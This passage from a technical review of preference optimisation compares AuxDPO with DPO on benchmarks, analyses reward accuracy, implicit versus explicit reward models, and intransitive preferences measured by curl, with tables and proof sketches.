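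With too much slack, the auxiliary variables would fit the preferences instead of the policy doing so. The published limit rules this out at β = 0.1, where δ can add only 0.2 to a reward gap. At β = 10, δ could add 20, which is more than enough to fit almost any preference. The limit therefore protects least against this at the large values of β for which the population guarantee holds.

If training makes only a single pass over the data, the learned values of the auxiliary variables cannot influence the policy. A pair's variables affect the policy only through that pair's own preference loss, because the penalty uses gradients at the reference and does not depend on θ. The variables still have their initial values when training reaches the pair, and training never returns to the pair after updating them. If δ starts at zero, the policy receives the same updates as in DPO. This does not apply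 to the exact version, whose coefficients c are shared across pairs, or to code that updates δ several times before updating the policy.

Varying λ gives some evidence on whether δ influences the policy. Gopalan and colleagues used λ = 1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and tried four values on Llama 3.2 1B, training and testing on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy on the smaller model rose over the starting model by 44.6% with λ = 10, 45.8% with λ = 1, 42.2% with λ = 0.1 and 39.3% with λ = 0.01, compared with 39.6% for DPO in the same setting. If δ had no influence on the policy, these AuxDPO results should have differed only by random variation between runs. So either δ did affect these runs, which would require something other than the single-pass procedure above, or the variation between runs is large.

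The weakest penalty produced no gain over DPO, which also counts against the idea that more slack is always better. The results are consistent with a moderate amount of slack being useful, and with the theory's claim that the constraint matters. Testing much larger values of λ would help to separate these explanations, because accuracy should fall back to DPO's level as λ increases if the null space contains only zero. Another control would replace the reference gradients with random vectors of the same lengths. If AuxDPO still beat DPO, the link to the local RLHF solution could not be the reason.

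### Results from comparing probabilities

In their main experiments, Gopalan and colleagues trained all the parameters of three open language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, which have roughly 8, 1.2 and 0.6 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts on subjects such as factuality, safety and following precise instructions, with responses marked as chosen or rejected. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions in 14 subjects, each with ten possible answers. To make preference pairs from MMLU-Pro, they treated the correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

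The in-domain experiments used 80% of a benchmark for training and the rest for testing. The transfer experiments used UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons, for training and the two benchmarks for testing. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, although the paper describes them as human preference data, so the transfer results measure how well a model learns from AI judgements.

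The first measure is accuracy, which is how often the trained model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one, using scores based on its output probabilities. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model.

| Model | Benchmark | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, transfer | AuxDPO, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
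| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO does better than DPO in all twelve comparisons, and its largest leads are in transfer to RewardBench 2. On that benchmark, AuxDPO improves Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy, while DPO lowers it below its level before training. IPO and DPOP, the two DPO variants from the three-response example, also lower it. Gopalan and colleagues use this case to illustrate AuxDPO in their conference slides. However, IPO does better than AuxDPO in transfer to MMLU-Pro with Llama 3.2 1B, where it gains 14.6% and AuxDPO gains 12.5%.

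These are relative changes, not percentage points. A gain of 86.4 percentage points would require a starting accuracy below 14%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. A relative gain of 86.4% implies a starting accuracy of at most 54%, so the starting model was close to guessing, at least on that in-domain test. The table does not give the absolute accuracies.

The measure also leaves out the reference policy. If the reference favours the rejected response, training can weaken that preference without reversing it, and the measure still counts the pair as a failure. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* argues for contextual preference accuracy, which would count the pair as a success. It measures how often the trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability, relative to the rejected one, than the reference does. Comparing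 the trained policy's probabilities directly better reflects which response the model would now produce, but the result depends partly on what the model favoured before training.

Llama 3.2 1B was also tested on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 human-labelled comparisons of AI assistants' replies. In-domain accuracy rose by 25.0% with AuxDPO, 23.7% with IPO, 20.1% with DPOP and 17.9% with DPO. In transfer, AuxDPO gained 13.1%, while the other three methods stayed within about 1% of the starting model. AuxDPO's in-domain lead over IPO is small, but its transfer result resembles those on RewardBench 2.

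### Generated answers on MMLU-Pro

For Llama 3.1 8B, Gopalan and colleagues also had the trained models generate answers to MMLU-Pro questions and checked them against the correct answers. This test is harder than comparing one correct answer with one incorrect answer, because the model has to produce the right answer out of ten. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

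| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

After training on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO leads DPO by 12.2 percentage points. With about 12,000 questions, the choice of questions adds around half a point of uncertainty to each score, too little to explain this gap. But the table does not show how much the scores vary between training runs.

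The results by subject are similar. Gopalan and colleagues list ten subjects, and DPO trained on UltraFeedback does worse than the starting model in five: biology, economics, health, history and law. In history, for example, accuracy falls from 38.1% to 32.6%. AuxDPO improves on the starting model in all ten subjects and raises accuracy in biology from 55.9% to 75.1%.

AuxDPO's advantage over DPO is larger when the test scores generated answers than when it compares probabilities. Training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO raises generated-answer accuracy by 55% in relative terms, compared with 7% for DPO. When the test compares probabilities on the same benchmark, the gains are 14% and 8%. A model can improve at generating answers without improving much at ranking given ones, for instance by learning to state its answer in the expected form. The starting model gets only 10% to 12% in engineering,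 chemistry and mathematics, about the same as random guessing, so some of its errors may be failures to follow the format rather than gaps in knowledge. Reporting how many outputs contained a recognisable answer would show how much of AuxDPO's lead comes from following the format better.

MMLU-Pro also fits the theory less well than a dataset of opinions would. Its labels always favour the correct answer, whereas the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards gives every response some chance of winning. The best possible reward gap is therefore infinite, and the result depends on the amount of training as well as on the minimum of the loss. An answer key contains few errors, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain AuxDPO's in-domain gain here. This is some evidence against the version of the slack explanation in which δ mainly absorbs mislabelled pairs.

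None of these experiments includes two-stage RLHF, so they do not directly test the case for AuxDPO, which is that it approaches the RLHF policy. A direct test would require training an RLHF policy on the same comparisons and measuring how close each method comes to it. Higher accuracy than DPO is useful to developers, but it could arise without any movement towards RLHF's solution. The researchers also selected λ = 1 because it gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro, the benchmarks on which they compared the methods. Tuning DPO equally carefully, including its β, might have narrowed the gap.

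### Training fewer parameters

If DPO's errors come from a limited policy class, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are trainable. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by training only the last 25%, 50% or 75% of a model's transformer blocks and comparing the results with full training. They kept the data and optimiser settings fixed and ran each configuration with 20 random seeds.

The in-domain tests of the two smaller models also included two settings with stricter limits on training. One trained only the last block. The other used low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added to a frozen model, in the attention layers of the last block. The adapters' rank, which sets their size, was 4.

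Accuracy generally rose with the share of trainable blocks, though the improvement slowed beyond 75%. AuxDPO often did better than DPO with the same share, especially on RewardBench 2, and Gopalan and colleagues report a significant advantage with LoRA and with the last block alone. The theory predicts this pattern, and these results are stronger evidence than the main tables because the repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance.

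However, even the smallest configuration may have too many parameters for the null space to explain the result. Rank-4 adapters in the last block of Llama 3.2 1B have about 53,000 parameters. With the usual initialisation, one of the two matrices in each adapter starts at zero, so only about 20,000 parameters have a non-zero gradient at the reference. In-domain training uses about 3,000 auxiliary variables for RewardBench 2 and 19,200 for MMLU-Pro. If the gradients are independent, the null space is trivial in both cases, and the exact version of AuxDPO is identical to DPO. If AuxDPO does have a real advantage here, either many gradients are dependent, or the training used a soft penalty and the gain came from the slack.

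Researchers could check this directly by computing the rank of the LoRA gradient matrix, which is small enough to store, to find the dimension of the null space. They could also create a setting where the theory clearly applies by using far more pairs than trainable parameters and sampling all the responses from the reference policy. UltraFeedback already has 680,000 auxiliary variables, compared with the adapters' 53,000 parameters, but the reported LoRA runs are all in-domain.

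If every appearance of a response kept its own variable, even a large number of pairs would not stop δ from adjusting most reward gaps independently, since there would be 680,000 variables and only 53,000 equations. The population theory avoids this because it has one variable per response and enough comparisons to connect all the responses to a prompt. Sharing each response's variable across its comparisons would bring the practical method closer to that theory.

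### Memory and training time

Gopalan and colleagues measured memory use while training Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs with about 192 GiB of memory each. The first and last GPUs used less memory than the other six.

| Memory per GPU, in GiB | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated, six middle GPUs | 16.25 | 17.4 |
| Allocated, first and last | 11.09 | 11.9 |
| Reserved, six middle GPUs | 25.94 | 81.2 |
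| Reserved, first and last | 20.24 | 54–55 |

Allocated memory is what the program's data occupy when measured. Reserved memory also includes GPU memory that the software has kept for reuse, so it reflects temporary peaks. Across all eight GPUs, AuxDPO allocated about 7% more than DPO but reserved three times as much, about 596 GiB compared with 196 GiB.

The extra reserved memory probably comes from the penalty, which needs a reference gradient for each response in the batch. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 29.9 GiB at four bytes per number. Storing eight of them for a batch of four pairs would take about 239 GiB, more than half of the extra. Training can release this space after each step, which would explain why the allocated figures are so similar. The auxiliary variables take less than 3 megabytes even for UltraFeedback, which has 680,000 of them.

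Reserved memory is the better guide to whether a training run will fit on a GPU. An 80 GB GPU could hold DPO's 26 GiB but not AuxDPO's 81 GiB. The reserved figure may overstate the minimum, because the software can reserve more memory than it needs when a GPU has plenty free. AuxDPO could also be implemented to use less memory. A single backward pass can compute the combined vector A_B δ_B without storing the separate gradients, and the penalty's gradient with respect to δ requires only the rate at which each log-probability changes along that vector.

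Gopalan and colleagues do not report training time, but the extra computation can be roughly estimated from the usual rule that a backward pass through a network takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. For each response, DPO needs a forward and a backward pass through the policy and a forward pass through the reference model. AuxDPO adds a backward pass through the reference model, which increases the computation by about half. Computing a separate gradient for each response could slow training further, because GPUs work most efficiently when they process several responses together. Unlike RLHF, AuxDPO does not need to generate new responses during training, but without measured times it is unclear how much of DPO's speed it retains.

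### Reviews, code and replication

Gopalan and colleagues presented the paper as an oral at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, which gives orals to a small share of accepted papers. This suggests that reviewers valued the work, but reviewers do not normally rerun experiments on large models. The published tests of AuxDPO on language models appear to come only from the team that designed it.

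The team released its code, so other researchers can check several of the open points without designing a new experiment. They could record δ and A_B δ_B during training, count how many times each auxiliary variable changes before the policy uses it, and repeat a run with δ fixed at its initial value. If the last run matched AuxDPO's accuracy, the learned variables could not be responsible for the gain.

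## Better fit and the accuracy of the learned reward

AuxDPO can fit preferences that DPO cannot, but part of that fit comes from δ, which developers discard after training. It is therefore useful to distinguish the loss on the training pairs, the reward accuracy on held-out pairs, and the average true reward of the policy's responses.

### Three measures that can disagree

The three-response example, with β = 1 and pair counts of 5, 5 and 50, shows how much these measures can differ. The loss in the table is the expected loss per comparison, and the held-out pairs occur in the same proportions as the training pairs.

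| Reward being scored | Loss | Reward accuracy | Average true reward of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.69 | 50% | 1.00 |
| DPO policy | 0.67 | 64% | 0.895 |
| AuxDPO, with δ | 0.56 | 74% | Not a policy |
| AuxDPO policy, without δ | 0.79 | 36% | 1.20 |

With δ included, AuxDPO has the best possible loss and accuracy. No reward could exceed 74% accuracy, because raters disagree. Without δ, the AuxDPO policy is worse than the reference on both measures, yet its responses have the highest average reward. Most of the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, the only pair the AuxDPO policy ranks wrongly. The DPO policy does the opposite, ranking only that pair correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of each pair, the DPO policy would score 37% and the AuxDPO policy 63%, so the choice of test pairs can change which policy scores higher.

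This makes AuxDPO's benchmark accuracies harder to interpret. With unlimited data, DPO reaches the lowest loss that its policy class allows on pairs like the training pairs. AuxDPO's theory gives no reason to expect its policy to rank such pairs more accurately than DPO's once δ is removed. Its in-domain gains over DPO may be real, but they would have to have another cause, such as less overfitting.

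Loss can also improve while accuracy falls on the same pairs, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Suppose a model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.55 on each of ten pairs. Its loss is 0.60 and its accuracy is 100%. If training raises nine of these probabilities to 0.95 and lowers the tenth to 0.45, the loss falls to 0.13 and the accuracy to 90%.

### How much accuracy a low loss guarantees

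*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* connects the first two measures through contextual preference accuracy, the measure from the previous section that compares the trained policy with the reference. It equals the reward accuracy of the implicit reward over the whole population of comparisons, with ties counted as half correct. Write Acc for a policy's accuracy and L for its expected loss on that population, and let Acc* and L* be the best values that any predictor of preferences could achieve. Then

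Acc* − Acc ≤ √2 · √(L − L*).

The proof starts with one pair of responses, where p is the true probability that raters choose the first and q is the predicted probability. Accuracy falls only if p and q lie on opposite sides of one half, and it then falls by |2p − 1|, which is at most 2|p − q|. The excess loss on the pair is KL(p ‖ q), and Pinsker's inequality gives |p − q| ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q)/2). Combining these inequalities and averaging over pairs gives the bound. The paper presents this as ordinary classification theory, and its contribution is to apply it to DPO.

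The guarantee is weak unless the excess loss is very small. An excess of 0.02 allows accuracy to be 20 percentage points below the best possible, and guaranteeing a shortfall under one point requires an excess below 0.00005. The bound is close to exact when preferences are nearly even. If raters choose one response 60% of the time and the model predicts just under 50%, the excess loss is about 0.02 and accuracy falls by 20 points. High accuracy does not similarly limit the excess loss. A model that predicts 51% where the truth is 90% has the best possible accuracy but an excess loss of 0.35.

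The loss that AuxDPO minimises includes δ, so using a low value of it in the inequality guarantees the accuracy of r̂_θ + δ, not r̂_θ alone. In the three-response example, the policy's own excess loss is 0.23, which allows a shortfall of up to 68 points, and the actual shortfall is 39. Researchers also rarely know L*, which depends on how often raters would disagree, because most datasets record one choice per pair.

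Even a policy with a perfect score can produce worse responses than the reference. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Raters compare only the first two and choose the first 91% of the time. At β = 1, a policy with probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89 matches that preference almost exactly, so it has practically no excess loss and the best possible accuracy. But it makes both of the compared responses less likely and the worst response more likely, which lowers the average reward from −0.1 to −0.79.

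### Rankings that training leaves unchanged

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examined a more direct measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs for which π_θ(y_w|x) is at least π_θ(y_l|x). The comparison does not use the reference model. Llama 2 7B Chat, Zephyr 7B DPO and most of the other tuned models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

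The researchers also trained three models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, with Pythia 2.8B, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Let c = log(π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), which is positive when the reference policy favours the rejected response. A short theorem shows that the trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). Training starts from a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 when c = 10 and to 0.018 when c = 40. Values of c this large are common because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so a difference in length alone can produce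 them.

Training can succeed and still leave a ranking unchanged. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the optimal policy reverses the ranking only if more than 73% of raters prefer y_w. The researchers allowed for this by computing the ranking accuracy of a perfectly optimised policy. For Zephyr 7B DPO on one dataset, the median of this ideal accuracy over different values of β was 99%, while the model itself scored 42%. The calculation treats a unanimous vote as near certainty, which may overstate the ideal accuracy, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

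The researchers acknowledge that ranking accuracy is a poor target by itself, since a model could classify the pairs well and still write badly. They checked this by having GPT-4 compare the model's responses with a baseline's. Early in training, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss was still improving.

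He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, found the same pattern for reward accuracy. When they trained a model with DPO on HH-RLHF, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as the policy moved away from the reference, while its win rate against the reference peaked and then declined. When they varied the amount of data in another experiment, accuracy levelled off at about half the dataset, but the win rate kept improving well beyond that point. Whether accuracy is flat or rising is therefore no evidence of whether the policy is still improving.

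A win rate from an AI judge is only a proxy for true reward, and judges have biases. But it is measured on the policy's own responses, whereas both kinds of accuracy are measured on responses the policy did not write.

### How implicit rewards generalise

Reward accuracy still matters when developers use the implicit reward to score new responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared it with explicit reward models like those in two-stage RLHF. They trained both kinds on one dataset and tested them on that dataset and five others, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model did better in 52% of the experiments on the training distribution and in over 90% of those on the other datasets. Across their tests under changed distributions, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on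 average and 7% at worst.

This difference also affected the policy. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label a model's new responses and continued DPO training on those labels. After two rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The experiment used only one model, which had 2 billion parameters.

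Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the difference in accuracy cannot be explained, as had been proposed, by good responses being harder to generate than to recognise. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by g while the probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(g/β). With g = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still produce a correct answer only about once in 45 million attempts.

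They confirmed this by training Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes through networks. A correct route visits every point once and returns to the start, so it is easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit one 98.0%. The policy that defines the implicit reward generated no correct routes, even for the networks in its training set.

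Razin and colleagues limit their claim to the accuracy of the reward, so it does not refute Swamy and colleagues' account of why two-stage RLHF produces better policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain differences between the policies.

### Competition between tokens

Razin and colleagues trace the difference in accuracy to the way each reward responds to a training step. An explicit reward model multiplies a hidden representation h(x, y), the list of numbers that the network computes from a prompt and response, by a vector of weights. If training changes only these weights, a step on one pair changes the reward of another response y′ to a prompt x′ by

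η g h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)),

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The reward rises if the new response's representation is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations, so they tend to rise together.

An implicit reward depends on token probabilities, which must sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes", "Sure" or "No", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and raters prefer "Yes" to "No". If training changes only the weights that turn the representation into token scores, a small step raises the score of "Yes" by s and lowers that of "No" by s. The log-probabilities change by 0.5s for "Yes", −0.5s for "Sure" and −1.5s for "No", so "Sure"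 becomes less likely even though it means the same as "Yes".

Razin and colleagues proved this for one-token responses. Training never changes the scores of tokens that appear in no training pair, so the ratio between the probabilities of two such tokens stays at its reference value. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, and accuracy on them remains at exactly 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward can rank the same tokens correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

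The theorem assumes that both rewards can rank every training pair correctly, so the failure does not come from too small a policy class. The theorem also applies to AuxDPO, because the auxiliary variables change the size of each training step but not which token scores the step changes. Unseen tokens therefore remain tied.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can rank the wrong response higher, not just score the two equally. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four hand-written responses of each kind. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time and so almost always preferred disagreement. This is an extreme case because the training data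 contained so few distinct responses.

They then trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary datasets, updating all the parameters. The rewording tests for UltraFeedback used paraphrases and translations of its responses into French and Spanish. The figures are average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
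| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Reworded responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fall from 97% to 52% on other mathematics problems is consistent with a reliance on particular tokens. This does not explain the third row, where the implicit reward leads by ten points, and Razin and colleagues leave that result open. They ruled out two other possible causes of the implicit reward's weakness. Removing the reference policy from its formula did not close the gap, and neither did training explicit reward models on the representations of every token instead of only the last.

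Like Lin and colleagues, they found that the explicit reward usually handles changes in wording better. The two sets of results differ on chat data from the training distribution, where Lin and colleagues found a near tie. The experiments used different models and training settings, and it is unclear which difference matters.

The explicit reward again did better on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Zhou and Li wrote four responses in different styles for each task, then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the most suitable of the four. With the same underlying network, Tulu 3 8B, an explicit reward model chose the right response in 62.7% of pairs, and the DPO model's implicit reward did so in 55.4%. They did not train policies with these rewards, and they warn that better benchmark scores may not lead to better policies.

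### Reward errors that speed up training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for that warning. It proves that some errors in a reward make reinforcement learning reach good responses sooner. The analysis covers policy gradient methods, which include PPO. The ordinary gradient for a tabular policy barely changes the parameters of rare responses, so a mediocre response that is already common can gain probability faster than a better but rarer one.

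In one of their examples, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01 for the best response, 0.2 for the mediocre one and 0.79 for the rest. The average reward is −0.62, so the mediocre response's parameter grows more than 17 times as fast as the best one's. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response. Learning then almost stops because nearly every response the policy samples earns the same reward.

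Suppose instead that the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. This response now has the same score as the bad ones, so the model's ranking accuracy is lower. But only the best response now scores above average, so the policy moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the initial policy gives the best response a low enough probability.

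Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong reward for a response that the policy almost never produces. An error can also be harmful without being large. For example, giving a middling reward to a common bad response can keep the policy producing that response for a long time, even if the reward model ranks the best response first.

This is consistent with the earlier result that exact RLHF with an accurate reward cannot do worse than DPO on the penalised objective. That result assumes the optimiser finds the maximum, and training on an erroneous reward cannot beat the maximum for the true reward. Beneficial errors help because real training is gradual and developers stop it after a limited time. The theorem covers only a single prompt with exact gradients and no KL penalty.

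To test how well accuracy predicts results, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores errors when all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation never reached 0.4, and for some models the correlations were negative. These experiments used explicit rewards, so they do not show how well an implicit reward's accuracy predicts the quality of its own policy.

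### What to measure when added variables improve the fit

For a method like AuxDPO, researchers should first compute the loss with and without δ, on both training and held-out pairs. The difference shows how much of the fit comes from the policy. A poor fit without δ is not necessarily a failure, since the AuxDPO policy in the three-response example fits poorly by design.

Reward accuracy should likewise use r̂_θ alone. A single average can hide opposite results, so the test should report accuracy separately for familiar responses, rewordings of them and other subjects, and give the mix of pairs in each. Reporting accuracy both with and without the reference policy would distinguish a policy that has only changed in the right direction from one that now favours the better response.

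Neither figure can replace a test of the responses the policy generates. Where a program or an answer key can check responses, researchers can measure the true reward directly, as Gopalan and colleagues did with generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Elsewhere they need raters or a judge that played no part in training. They should compare methods at several KL divergences from the reference, because DPO's win rate can peak and then fall. At a single checkpoint, AuxDPO might lead only because DPO has passed its peak or because AuxDPO has moved further from the reference.

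## Preferences that no single score can represent

A larger policy class would fix the three-response example. But when no Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' preferences, DPO has some error however large the network is. So does the reward model in two-stage RLHF, because both methods give each response to a prompt a single score.

### Curl around three responses

For a given prompt, let p(y, y′) be the probability that raters prefer y to y′, and let f(y, y′) = log(p(y, y′)/(1 − p(y, y′))) be the log-odds. Under a Bradley–Terry model, f(y, y′) is the difference between two rewards. Going round three responses, each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total

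f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁)

is zero. This total is called the curl. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* proves the converse as well: if the curl is zero for every three responses, some score reproduces all the log-odds. The proof picks any response y₀ and gives each response y the score f(y, y₀). Zero curl on y, y′ and y₀ then means that f(y, y′) = f(y, y₀) − f(y′, y₀).

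Suppose that raters choose y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁, each with probability 0.7. Each log-odds is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847, so the curl is about 2.54. If all three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when the three scores are equal, because the loss is convex and cycling the three responses leaves the preferences unchanged. The best score model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair, and DPO returns the reference policy at any β, even with a tabular class.

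Preferences with a consistent order can have curl too. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for y₁ over y₂, for y₂ over y₃ and for y₁ over y₃, so raters choose the first response in each of these pairs about 73% of the time. The curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the best-fitting scores for neighbouring responses are about 0.68 apart, which predicts 66%, 66% and 80% for the three pairs. These scores rank the responses correctly but understate the first two preferences and overstate the third.

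### The loss that remains

Triangle-curl is the average squared curl over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. The curl is zero if any response is drawn more than once. In the 0.7 cycle, the three draws are all different with probability 2/9, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 × 2.54², or about 1.44.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* uses this quantity to bound the excess loss over the best possible predictor, which need not use scores. For any class of scores, the smallest excess loss is at most

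(1/8) × capacity error + (1/24) × triangle-curl.

The factor 1/8 arises because the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so an error e in a pair's log-odds raises the expected loss on that pair by at most e²/8. The score whose gaps best fit the true log-odds in mean squared error gives each response its average log-odds against a random alternative. The capacity error is the mean squared difference between this score's gaps and the nearest gaps that the class can express. The best-fitting score's own mean squared error is exactly one third of the triangle-curl, and multiplying that third by 1/8 gives the factor 1/24.

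The excess loss is also at least (a²/6) × triangle-curl if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between a and 1 − a. The table gives both the upper and lower bounds for equally likely responses and an unrestricted class of scores. The lower bound uses the largest a that the true preferences and the best score allow.

| Preferences | Curl | Triangle-curl | Lower bound | Smallest excess loss | Upper bound |
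|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle with probability 0.7 | 2.54 | 1.44 | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Cycle with probability 0.99 | 13.8 | 42.2 | 0.0007 | 0.42 | 1.76 |
| Consistent order, log-odds of 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.0015 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

In the first row, predicting 0.5 where the truth is 0.7 adds 0.082 to the expected loss on each pair of different responses, and two thirds of independent draws produce such a pair. The upper bound is close in the first and third rows. It is loose for near-unanimous raters because the logistic loss flattens as predictions become extreme. The proof of the lower bound derives the larger factor a(1 − a)/6 before simplifying it, and the unsimplified factor gives a bound of 0.050 for the first row. Both bounds require finite log-odds, so they do not apply to raters who always agree or to labels from an answer key.

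### What more capacity and more data can do

The paper applies these bounds to a standard kind of network, assuming that the best score varies smoothly with the prompt and response. Larger networks can make the capacity error arbitrarily small but do not change the triangle-curl term, so the two faults are separate. Gopalan and colleagues studied a case with capacity error but no curl, and the 0.7 cycle has curl but no capacity error.

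The theorem gives little guidance on how large a real network must be. Its bound on the capacity term is proportional to (depth × width) raised to the power −4h/k, where k is the number of values that encode the prompt and response, and h, at most 1, measures smoothness. With h = 1 and k = 1,000, doubling the width lowers the bound by about 0.3%. The policies in the theorem also multiply the reference by an exponential of the score and renormalise over all responses. A language model cannot do this directly, for the same reasons that a policy is harder to learn than a reward.

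A further theorem adds the effect of a finite dataset. It assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss and that scores stay between −B and B. With n comparisons, two more terms join the upper bound. One depends on how easily the class can fit random labels, so it can rise as the network grows. The other, for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, is about

2 log(1 + e^(2B)) × √(1.84/n).

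For B = 5 and 60,000 comparisons, this is 0.11, twice the excess loss of the 0.7 cycle. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 7 million comparisons. The theorem shows that the three sources of error add up separately, but its numbers are too coarse for us to tell which one dominates in a given training run.

### Auxiliary variables and the cycle

In its theoretical form, AuxDPO still gives each response a single score, r̂_θ + δ, and the differences between these scores also sum to zero around any cycle of three responses. AuxDPO can therefore match the best single score but cannot improve on it, so the excess loss of 0.055 remains.

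The number of comparisons per pair also affects the result again. Suppose the policy class is the one from the three-response example, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, the reference is uniform, β = 1, and the raters follow the 0.7 cycle. With equal counts, AuxDPO leaves the policy at the reference. With 50 comparisons of y₁ with y₃ and 5 of each other pair, the best-fitting score puts y₂ above y₁ by 0.36. AuxDPO then moves θ to −0.18 and makes y₂ more likely than y₁, although 70% of raters prefer y₁. If the 50 comparisons are of y₁ with y₂ instead, θ moves to +0.36.

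The practical version of AuxDPO has separate variables for each training pair, and these can account for a cycle completely. Suppose each response has δ = 0.42 in the pair where it is preferred and −0.42 in the pair where it is not, so that y₁ has 0.42 against y₂ and −0.42 against y₃. Every predicted preference in the cycle is then 0.7 while the policy stays at the reference. With equal counts, each response's variables add up to zero, so they satisfy the null-space constraint exactly.

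Developers discard δ after training, so the policy learns nothing about the cycle. That may be harmless, since a policy cannot favour response A over B, B over C and C over A. Absorbing the cycle in δ could also help when some comparisons are more frequent than others, because the most frequent one might otherwise determine an arbitrary winner. But minimising the loss does not guarantee that δ absorbs the cycle, because other values of θ fit equally well with other values of δ.

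### Pooled raters and finer representations

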